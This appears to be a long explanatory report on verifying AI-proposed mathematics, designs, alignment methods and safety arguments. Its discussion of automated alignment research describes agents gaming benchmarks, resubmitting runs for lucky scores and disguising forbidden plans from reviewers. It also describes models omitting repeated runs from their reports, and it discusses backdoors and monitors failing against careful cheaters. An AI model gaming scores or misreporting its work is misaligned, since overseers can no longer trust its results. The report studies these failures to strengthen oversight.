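Someone inspecting a suspect neural network has to guess what a flaw would look like. They don't have to guess if a program people trust checks every step of a proof that the AI supplies with its design. The program rejects any false step, whether the AI was lying or mistaken. In 2026 mathematicians began to accept major results on this basis.

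### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, with a large shared library called Mathlib. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean expands the proof into a fully explicit object, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it.

The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, just as programmers treat 7 as an object of the type "whole number". A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If the author applies this function to a proof of something other than A, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the step. A proof can contain millions of steps, but each one is trivial to check.

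The software that searches for a proof can therefore be unreliable or even hostile. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) points out that an error in untrusted search software can make a check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement. The kernel is a few thousand lines of code, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. Programmers have written other kernels in other languages. Running a proof through these as well gives good but imperfect protection, because independently written programs sometimes share mistakes.

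Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, but an author can add more, and a single false one, such as 0 = 1, would make every statement provable. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for a missing proof. One command lists everything a theorem assumes, so reviewers can easily find added axioms and missing proofs.

No Lean command checks that the definitions and the statement mean what they are supposed to mean, so a person has to read them. For example, if an author defines "prime" to mean "odd", Lean will accept an easy proof that there are infinitely many "primes".

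### Seventeen million lines that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof, although nobody yet understood the argument.

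They checked whether the formal statement was right, whether the code compiled, whether the code proved that statement, and whether the proof was valid. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published these four tests nine days earlier.

Reviewers had to read only a few lines to check the statement, because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted definition of the hypothesis. It says that if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to return something for every input, so the definition excludes 1. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge could not word the hypothesis to suit his proof, because the definition already existed. In the terms used for elliptic curves, the statement was fully rigid.

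In a library that size, an author could redefine a familiar symbol so that the final theorem looks right but means something else. To rule this out, the community wrote the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of the other checks. All 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and an independent kernel written in Rust accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product.

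Claude wrote one of the other checkers, con-leche, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). If con-leche had been the only checker, the same AI would have written both the proof and the program that checked it. But Lean's official kernel and several programs by other people also accepted the proof, so the result doesn't depend on con-leche.

### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. For the matrix

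$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$$

the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Larger matrices follow the same pattern, with the permanent replacing every minus sign by a plus. The determinant of an $n \times n$ matrix takes a number of operations that grows like a power of $n$. Valiant conjectured that the permanent takes more than any power of $n$.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ operations, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor, and that OpenAI proved a lower bound of $\exp(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n))$. Both bounds grow faster than any power of $n$, but far more slowly than the roughly $2^n$ operations that the best known method uses.

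Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's release included 324 Lean files, containing about 73,000 lines, and a 70-page paper credited to Claude. According to the repository, no human mathematician had checked the proof.

Readers still need to check the wording of the theorem. Aaronson notes that the bounds on the permanent exclude number systems of characteristic 2, where $1 + 1 = 0$. In these systems $-1$ equals $1$, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. Anthropic's title refers to "every field", so for these systems the theorem has to use a different polynomial. A reader who took "VP ≠ VNP over every field" to mean that the permanent is always hard would be wrong, even though the proof is correct.

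### OpenAI's October release

Most AI-written mathematics comes with weaker checks. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

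*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. About 42% of the top-line results had Lean versions. *'Pure insanity'* (Signal Desk, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" and had revised more than a dozen manuscripts within two days.

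The Lean versions greatly reduce what people have to read. An earlier OpenAI release of ten results ran to 249 pages, but checking the translation into Lean meant comparing only twelve formal statements, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. OpenAI's file listed those statements as "agent-reviewed", meaning AI agents had done the comparison. For the other 58% of the October results, somebody has to follow the argument itself.

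### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A short example shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Suppose an AI designs a program for bank accounts and promises that no withdrawal can leave a customer overdrawn. It supplies this theorem, where $b$ is the balance and $w$ is the withdrawal:

```
theorem no_overdraft (b w : ℕ) : b - w ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof. The symbol ℕ means that $b$ and $w$ are natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since subtraction must return a natural number, Lean defines $2 - 3$ to be 0. The theorem means only that a natural number is never negative, and the proof uses that fact.

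The real program may use ordinary integers. A customer with 2 pounds who withdraws 3 then has a balance of −1, so the promise is false. If the author replaces ℕ with ℤ, the symbol for the integers, no proof can exist, because $b = 2$ and $w = 3$ is a counterexample.

The author could repair the statement by adding the condition $w \le b$. The theorem would then be true and meaningful, but reviewers would have to ask which part of the program enforces it. Conditions can also hide a flaw. If a theorem assumes both $w \le b$ and $w > b$, any conclusion follows, since no numbers satisfy both.

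Eigner and colleagues suggest that reviewers change one part of the statement and run the check again, which would expose the original mistake. If they replaced $w$ with $1000w$, the proof would still pass, showing that the theorem doesn't depend on how much the customer withdraws.

The convention is often harmless. The same researchers checked the claim that 6 divides $n^3 - n$ for every natural number $n$. Since $n^3$ is never smaller than $n$, Lean's subtraction gives the ordinary answer.

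### Mistranslations in practice

These mistakes are harder to see in longer texts. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its accompanying Lean version. At one step, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different proof in Lean.

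Neither mismatch casts doubt on the final theorem, which Lean checked using a different argument from the paper's. But that check doesn't establish that the paper's argument is correct. An AI that keeps revising its Lean code until the code compiles may fix an error in the written proof without reporting it. In a small test, the researchers gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof based on a different factorisation.

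If a team only wants to know whether a design meets its specification, a change to the statement being proved can mislead it, but a change to the argument is harmless. The most worrying evidence on statements comes from a project in which Meta used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about half a million lines of Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a reviewer from the Lean community, couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. That is one reviewer's verdict on one book, but Lean had accepted the code, and other AIs had done most of the checks on its meaning.

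Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. Their example is a text that defines a number as the smallest one with some property. If no number has the property, the text is meaningless, but the translation still compiles because Lean's standard function returns 0. Deciding in general whether such a number exists is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. The theorem rules out a perfect translator, but it concerns the worst case, and people can't answer every such question either. Experiments are needed to measure how often AI mistranslates ordinary statements.

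### A procedure for checking AI results

Eigner and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, distinguishes the author's claim, the formal version of it that a tool checks, and the tool's verdict. A proof checker produces the verdict from the formal version, but it doesn't check that the formal version matches the claim, so the framework adds an audit for that.

Reviewers first freeze the list of claims, so that nobody can replace a hard claim with an easier one. Several tools then check each claim. The code for each tool is written from the frozen wording, because copying another tool's code would copy its mistakes. An auditor translates the code literally back into words and compares the result with the frozen wording. People step in to state the claims, choose between readings of an ambiguous claim, decide what to do about mismatches, and accept the final verdict.

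They tried the checking stage on two short claims. One was that the largest value of $xe^{-x}$ for $x \ge 0$ is 0.37. The true maximum is $1/e = 0.36788\ldots$, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system checked both readings in Lean, which refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, leaving the author to say which was meant.

The researchers didn't run the audit on this example or measure how many errors the framework catches. One AI wrote the code for all the tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way in each. They acknowledge this and recommend repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer.

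### AlphaEvolve's circuit

For at least one AI-proposed design, engineers have used a simpler specification, the design it replaced. In AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google gave it an arithmetic circuit from the part of its AI chips (TPUs) that multiplies matrices. The engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily but wanted it to take up less area and use less power.

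AlphaEvolve found a short rewrite of a TPU circuit, removing unnecessary bits. According to DeepMind's 2025 paper on the system, every proposal had to pass verification that the circuit still worked, and the TPU designers confirmed this change. Google then included it in the design of an upcoming TPU. The gain was small, since software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving. The same company produced both the proposal and the checks, though its engineers had good reason to want a working chip.

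The paper doesn't name the verification tools, but the standard method for this kind of problem is equivalence checking. An engineer connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs and asks a solver whether any input $x$ gives

$$f_{\text{old}}(x) \neq f_{\text{new}}(x).$$

If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits always agree. Suppose a circuit multiplies two numbers from 0 to 3. The largest product is 9, which needs four bits, so a fifth output bit would always be 0 and the engineer can remove it. One could check this by trying all 16 pairs of inputs. Two 32-bit inputs have $2^{64}$ possible pairs of values, which is too many to try, so the solver has to reason about the structure of the circuits.

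Equivalence was a usable specification because the old circuit defined the correct output for every input, so no one had to write down in words what the circuit was for. The old circuit also predated AlphaEvolve's proposal, and people who understood it had already accepted it.

This kind of specification preserves any mistake in the original. In 1994 Intel discovered that its Pentium processor divided some numbers wrongly, and a circuit equivalent to the faulty one would have done the same. Matching outputs also doesn't guarantee matching timing or power use. That matters little for most arithmetic, but a cryptographic chip can give correct outputs while its power use reveals the key. A team that wants an AI to design something new has no old version to compare it with.

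For new designs, an established definition can sometimes serve the same purpose. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, a Microsoft system that designs algorithms and writes proofs about them. Some of its algorithms must satisfy differential privacy, a definition from 2006 that limits how much any one person's data can affect what an algorithm publishes. Algorithmist also found an error in a published human-written proof and gave a counterexample with only three items. Its own proofs are in ordinary prose and other AI agents review them, so they lack the assurance that Lean provides.

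### Formal specifications for AI safety

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems as a whole. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a certain harm is below one in a million.

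The usual objection is that this moves the difficulty into the model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that many of the threats people care about most are too complex to model well enough. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the risk of harm that the verifier proves within the model, and $\delta$ the chance that the model or the specification has left out something important. Then

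$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, the bound is about 1%. A better proof that reduced $\varepsilon$ to one in a billion would barely change the bound.

The objection is more serious if an untrusted AI also wrote the specification, since it could choose a plausible one that its flawed design satisfies. Even an honestly written proof can address the wrong threat. For example, a proof that Dual EC was secure against outsiders would not have covered attacks by the holder of the secret number.

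Defenders of the framework reply that a specification can rule out particular harms in a particular setting, and err on the side of caution, without describing everything people value. They also argue that people can inspect an explicit world model more easily than the weights of a neural network, and that AI can help write both the model and the specification for people to review. A deployed system can also switch to a safe mode when events don't match the model.

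Ordinary software gives some support to the first reply. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The specification covers only the program's behaviour and assumes that the hardware works. Even so, professional attackers in a US defence project failed to take control of an unmanned helicopter whose main computer ran seL4, although the project team had given them access to a less critical component. But seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, and its designers knew exactly what it was supposed to do.

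*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues including Tegmark, tested whether language models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, and on 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. AI was therefore improving quickly at writing proofs even before the results of 2026.

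In *VERINA*, Zhe Ye and colleagues also asked models to write the specifications for 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct specifications for 51% of the tasks and successful proofs for 3.6%. Current models would surely do better at both, since o4-mini is long obsolete. However, Lean rejects every failed proof, while it can accept a wrong specification without warning. The researchers could count the wrong specifications only because people had already written correct versions to compare them with.

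A team that adopts an AI's design can protect itself by writing the specification before the AI starts work, as Mathlib's contributors had done for the Riemann Hypothesis. If the team can't manage that, it can ask two unrelated groups or models to write one each. Lean can then check a proof that the two specifications are equivalent, or a counterexample showing where they differ. The comparison catches a mistake that only one group or model made, but not a danger that both overlooked. Specifications also work only for properties that somebody can define formally, which include an overdraft or a correct product but not, so far, an honest answer.

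## AI-proposed training methods judged by experiment

People can count how often a model lies on a set of test questions, even though nobody can yet define honesty in the proof assistant Lean. If an AI proposes a training method meant to make models more honest, a team can train a small model with it and count the lies again. The team can find out that the method failed without following the AI's reasoning.

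According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some AI development projects, while people set the priorities and judge the results. At Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on alignment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, giving AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including lying under pressure, flattering users, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests.

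### How the agents worked

For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule, and a small open model that clearly showed the failure. Five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey that other agents had compiled and could see each other's results. In each round, an agent proposed a method, trained the small model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring.

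On each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A method that raises a model from 40% honest answers to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so uneven results lower it. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

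The agents could not use benchmark questions as training data, or copy answers from themselves or any stronger model. Without the rule against copying, a small model could have improved just by imitating Claude. Such a result would not help align the most capable model available, which has no better model to imitate.

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the text so that the agent could not revise the description after seeing the score. One AI reviewer checked the code for rule violations. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce it. Any later edit to the code required a new review.

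The scoring program also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It disqualified a method if the trained model did clearly worse than the original on any of the three.

The agents never saw the remaining tests. One was a held-out benchmark, which measured the same failure with different material and was stored in an account the agents' software had no permission to read. Another was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, talks to the model, and passes the transcript to an AI judge. The researchers also applied the methods to larger models.

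### What the methods achieved

On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and almost all the audits showed less of the bad behaviour.

The gains varied widely. The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks, while the best method against sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) closed 26%.

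The winning method for reducing deception trained the model on its own answers. The model first answered plain questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. It was then trained to give the same answers when someone offered a tip for a more welcome answer or inserted a false statement into the text. To keep the model from learning to contradict everything, the method paired each false statement with a true one worded the same way.

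The method improved audit results less than benchmark results. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the deception score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7. That closes a little over a quarter of the gap, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The two scales are not equivalent, because the auditor looks for trouble and the judge scores the worst moment in each conversation. Still, the audit score is probably a better guide to how the model would behave with someone determined to make it lie.

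A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the top-ranked method. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't tell whether the agents had begun to improve the benchmark score without improving the behaviour. One method near the bottom had a positive benchmark score but left the model more deceptive in audits than it had been before training.

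The researchers got clearer evidence of overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test, when they gave a team only one benchmark to work on. The task was to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the data it was processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, so anyone who saw only this result would have thought the problem mostly solved. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% of the gap on the other.

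A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the agents worked on ten failures at once. Their highest-scoring method reached 48 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused harmless requests more often than before. The best acceptable method scored 22. The researchers caught the problem because they had expected this shortcut and measured refusals from the start.

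The check on general ability was looser. It used so few test questions that it was sure to detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

### The comparison with human researchers

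Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

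The study acknowledges that the comparison favours the agents. The agents could test and revise about 150 methods for each failure, whereas the people submitted an average of about four ideas and never saw a result. The agents' best score is also partly luck, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, but an idea scores zero if even one benchmark fails to improve.

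For deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning idea both involved training the model to repeat under pressure what it had said without pressure. The agents may have done better mostly because they could refine the idea. In a separate experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that on problems with a clear score, the number of attempts matters more than the starting point.

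### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Small models are convenient for experiments, but developers want to align large ones. Chen and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a standard index. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally does before release. This setup resembles the plan for each generation of AI to help align the next.

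Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, while published training recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands or more for this stage. It reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

This is impressive, but the two figures measure only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, while Anthropic's own training has to cover many others. The audits are also weaker evidence here than in the main study, where Petri was an independent test, because Petri supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise.

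To save time, the researchers let Sonnet 5 supply only the training data, not the training method. This also makes the result easier to inspect, because one person could read all 2,400 examples in a working week, at a minute each. Nobody could read the finished model's weights in this way.

### Rule-breaking and what caught it

After the main runs, another AI monitor read the full record of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 examined every case it flagged. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents had built training data to resemble a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

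Resubmitting a method can raise its best score because scores vary from run to run. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the best of ten runs of the same method will on average be about 4.6 points above the method's true score. Retesting the winner removes this inflation, because luck on one test doesn't carry over to another. Only one of the 39 attempts, a rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the study reports.

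The 2.4% includes only what the monitor noticed. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and that an agent more determined to get a high score might tamper with the scoring or choose which runs to report. The monitor also relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and an agent that cheated more carefully might not do that.

### When the AI reports its own results

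In Anthropic's study, a separate program produced the scores, so nobody had to rely on an agent's own account. Two other studies from 2026 show why separate scoring matters.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a new training technique. Neither model had seen the technique, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent one as good. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

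The models' reports made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats in passing, and Sol left them out. Both described their methods at length as if the methods were new and effective, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye don't consider the reports directly untrue, and leave open whether the models were cheating or confused. Either way, the researchers had to check every result themselves.

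Evaluators who only want to measure a model's ability have the same difficulty. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating.

An honest report can also draw the wrong conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two write-ups and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

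The agents had done all the engineering without help, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of hidden or falsified results. The problem was the agents' judgement. One agent was supposed to design a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. It tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. The experiments were real, but they didn't rule out other signals, and the reviewer called the conclusion "a huge leap".

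AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a new approach. Each agent finished with more than half of its model-usage budget left.

This study is small, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. However, a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults. The results probably differ from Anthropic's mostly because of the task. Anthropic's agents could see from a score within an hour or so whether an idea had worked, while the agents in this study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

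### Where held-out tests stop

Some safeguards in Anthropic's study have counterparts in cryptography. Freezing a method's description before the score arrives prevents the kind of retrospective explanation that made the Russian S-box so hard to assess. Hiding the final test works like the salt for random number generators, because the proposer can't prepare for either. This protection was imperfect, since most of the held-out benchmarks were already public and an agent that knew the literature could have guessed some of them. The audits were harder to anticipate because the auditor made up new scenarios.

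Claude models proposed the study's methods, reviewed the code, conducted and judged the audits, and looked for cheating. The study had no rival teams like those in the AES competition, who gained by breaking each other's ciphers. An attack on the winning methods by people or an unrelated model would be more informative than another review by Claude.

Held-out tests are good at catching overfitting, lucky scores and ordinary mistakes, because these affect a large share of cases, but they are likely to miss a flaw that appears only under a rare condition. The benchmarks had about 200 test cases each on average. If the cases are independent, a flaw that appears in one test case in ten would almost certainly show up, while one that appears in one in a thousand would have an 18% chance of showing up. For one in a million the chance is 0.02%, and testers would need about three million cases to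 have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw. An auditor searching for flaws does better than random sampling if it has some idea where to look, but not if the condition that triggers the flaw is an arbitrary secret.

Statistical tests of random number generators could not have revealed the replaced $Q$ at Juniper. Similarly, the experiments in Anthropic's study could not have ruled out an undetectable backdoor in the methods, though none of them is known to contain a backdoor.

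Tests also miss whatever nobody thought to measure, much as the DES criteria only partly covered linear cryptanalysis. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, so agents can't work on them. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI will show. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days, so each experiment on them would take days instead of half an hour.

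The study also does not test, among other things, whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. Its measures of general ability cover only three skills. The title used on Anthropic's own site, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, fits the evidence less well than the narrower title, which limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

A team that wanted more protection than tests can give could rebuild a method from its frozen paper, which has to contain enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The team would write its own code, generate new training examples and draw its own random numbers. This would remove anything hidden in the agent's versions, but not a flaw in the idea itself. Generating a new $Q$ for Dual EC would similarly have removed any backdoor hidden in the original $Q$.

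## AI-proposed theories and safety arguments that people must judge

Sometimes an AI proposes an idea with no proof to check and no experiment that would settle it. It might offer a theory of how a model's goals form during training, a written account of the values a future system should have, or an argument that a system is safe to deploy. Experiments on today's models can test parts of such a proposal, but people have to judge whether the results will hold for a more capable system.

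### Evaluating and generating

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that researchers aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned well enough to help align more capable ones. One of his reasons in *Alignment MVP* was that evaluating an idea is often easier than generating it. He found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of a good one, and he wondered how good the best of a million AI-generated ideas would be. He also argued that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they won't recognise one from a human researcher either.

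Alignment researchers argued about this at length in the comments under a link to the post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. One critic replied that selecting proposals because they look promising to a reviewer also selects the ones that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

A defender of the plan answered that this depends on the field. In mathematics and physics, good work is far easier to recognise than to produce, but in fields that rest on complicated judgements it is only slightly easier. Alignment seemed to the defender to be somewhere in the middle. The critic thought evaluation is easy only in fields with precise definitions of what they study, which alignment lacks. The defender replied that good definitions are also easier to recognise than to invent.

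That is probably true on average, but a definition can look right and still leave out the case that matters, as "secure against outsiders" did for Dual EC.

### What AES shows about evaluation

Another critic in the thread named cryptography and philosophy as fields where people too readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. The defender said there was "basically no question" that good cryptosystems are easier to recognise than to generate, and said the same of attacks.

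The critic then guessed that people spent perhaps a tenth as long designing AES as they had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, for instance by discovering differential cryptanalysis. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. The critic suggested that if someone learned how to recognise a secure cipher for certain, finding one would be trivial by comparison.

The defender counted only the work of judging one more design with the knowledge a field already has, while the critic also counted the work of getting that knowledge. Reviewers could narrow the 15 AES entries to one in about two years partly because cryptographers had spent the previous decade studying differential and linear attacks. A team judging an AI's theory of alignment has no comparable list of attacks to try.

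They also had different judgements in mind, since confirming an attack is much easier than establishing that none exists. In a separate discussion of software, one participant said that people can easily verify a correct report of a security hole. Another answered that fixing one reported hole after another never shows that none are left. With a theory, people can dispute even the report of a flaw. If a reviewer objects that a theory of goal formation ignores some kind of training, its author can reply that the omission doesn't matter, and they can't settle the disagreement by running a program.

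The critic's last word was that cryptography is simply easier than alignment, and that philosophy might be the better comparison.

### Underhanded code, DES and Dual EC

A later forum exchange returned to the question using the Underhanded C Contest, in which people compete to write innocent-looking programs that misbehave. One participant had looked at the winning programs from 2008 and had no idea what was going on in them. This participant took the contest as evidence that evaluating software isn't easy, and expected AI systems to produce things at least as complicated. The other thought that a decent engineer with ordinary testing tools would catch nearly all the entries. This second participant also argued that software companies cope with careless and even hostile employees, and that a developer could stop using an AI it caught cheating, much as a company fires people.

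The sceptic also cited DES, whose tables outsiders understood only after differential cryptanalysis became public, and Dual EC, which by the sceptic's account took more than five years to catch. But experts had found the Dual EC backdoor by 2005 and explained it in public in 2007, and NIST still kept the generator until 2014. An alignment team could have the same problem if reviewers find a flaw in a theory but nobody with authority has to respond.

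The optimist's best point was that it is hard to plant a bug that survives careful testing and still produces a specific outcome. This is less reassuring about theories, because a bad safety argument does its damage by making people too confident and doesn't have to produce a specific outcome.

### Counting persuasive proposals

One commenter on Leike's plan put invented numbers on the problem. Of the $2^{10000}$ texts that are 10,000 bits long, suppose that $2^{200}$ are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer and $2^{100}$ are actually correct. If an AI picked at random among the promising ones, and all the correct ones looked promising, its proposal would be correct with probability

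$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{200}} = 2^{-100}.$$

Something other than the reviewer's approval must therefore steer the AI towards the truth, since all $2^{200}$ proposals already have that approval. More careful review would help, but not enough. The commenter supposed that $2^{150}$ proposals would still convince an expert after five years of thought, which leaves a chance of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a thousand trillion.

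The defender objected that the argument applies equally to people. Most of the persuasive papers a human could write are wrong too, yet people write correct ones. The argument's conclusion also hardly changes with the reviewer's skill unless the reviewer is nearly perfect, and the defender found this obviously mistaken. The defender suggested instead imagining that the work is delegated to clever people without a conscience, and asking whether they would find it easier to fool the reviewer or to do the job. Fooling the reviewer is easier in a short review, but the defender expected that good work would soon become easier in a long one with well-informed critics pointing out holes, depending on the kind of work.

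The objection to the arithmetic is right, because nobody picks proposals at random. An honest researcher starts from what seems true and only then tries to be convincing. But accepting the objection means accepting the point the critics most needed, that reviewers of human work rely on the author's honesty as well as their own skill. As one critic put it, people make honest mistakes but seldom choose a proposal because it is wrong and looks sound. Human authors can also examine their own reasoning. An AI's real reasoning may be so unlike ours that faking a line of thought we can follow would be easier for it than using one.

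Leike joined the discussion and distinguished two versions of his claim. In the strong version, unaided people can tell good proposals from bad, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought this unlikely, though possible for the first AI systems that are useful for alignment. He was fairly optimistic about the weaker version, in which people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

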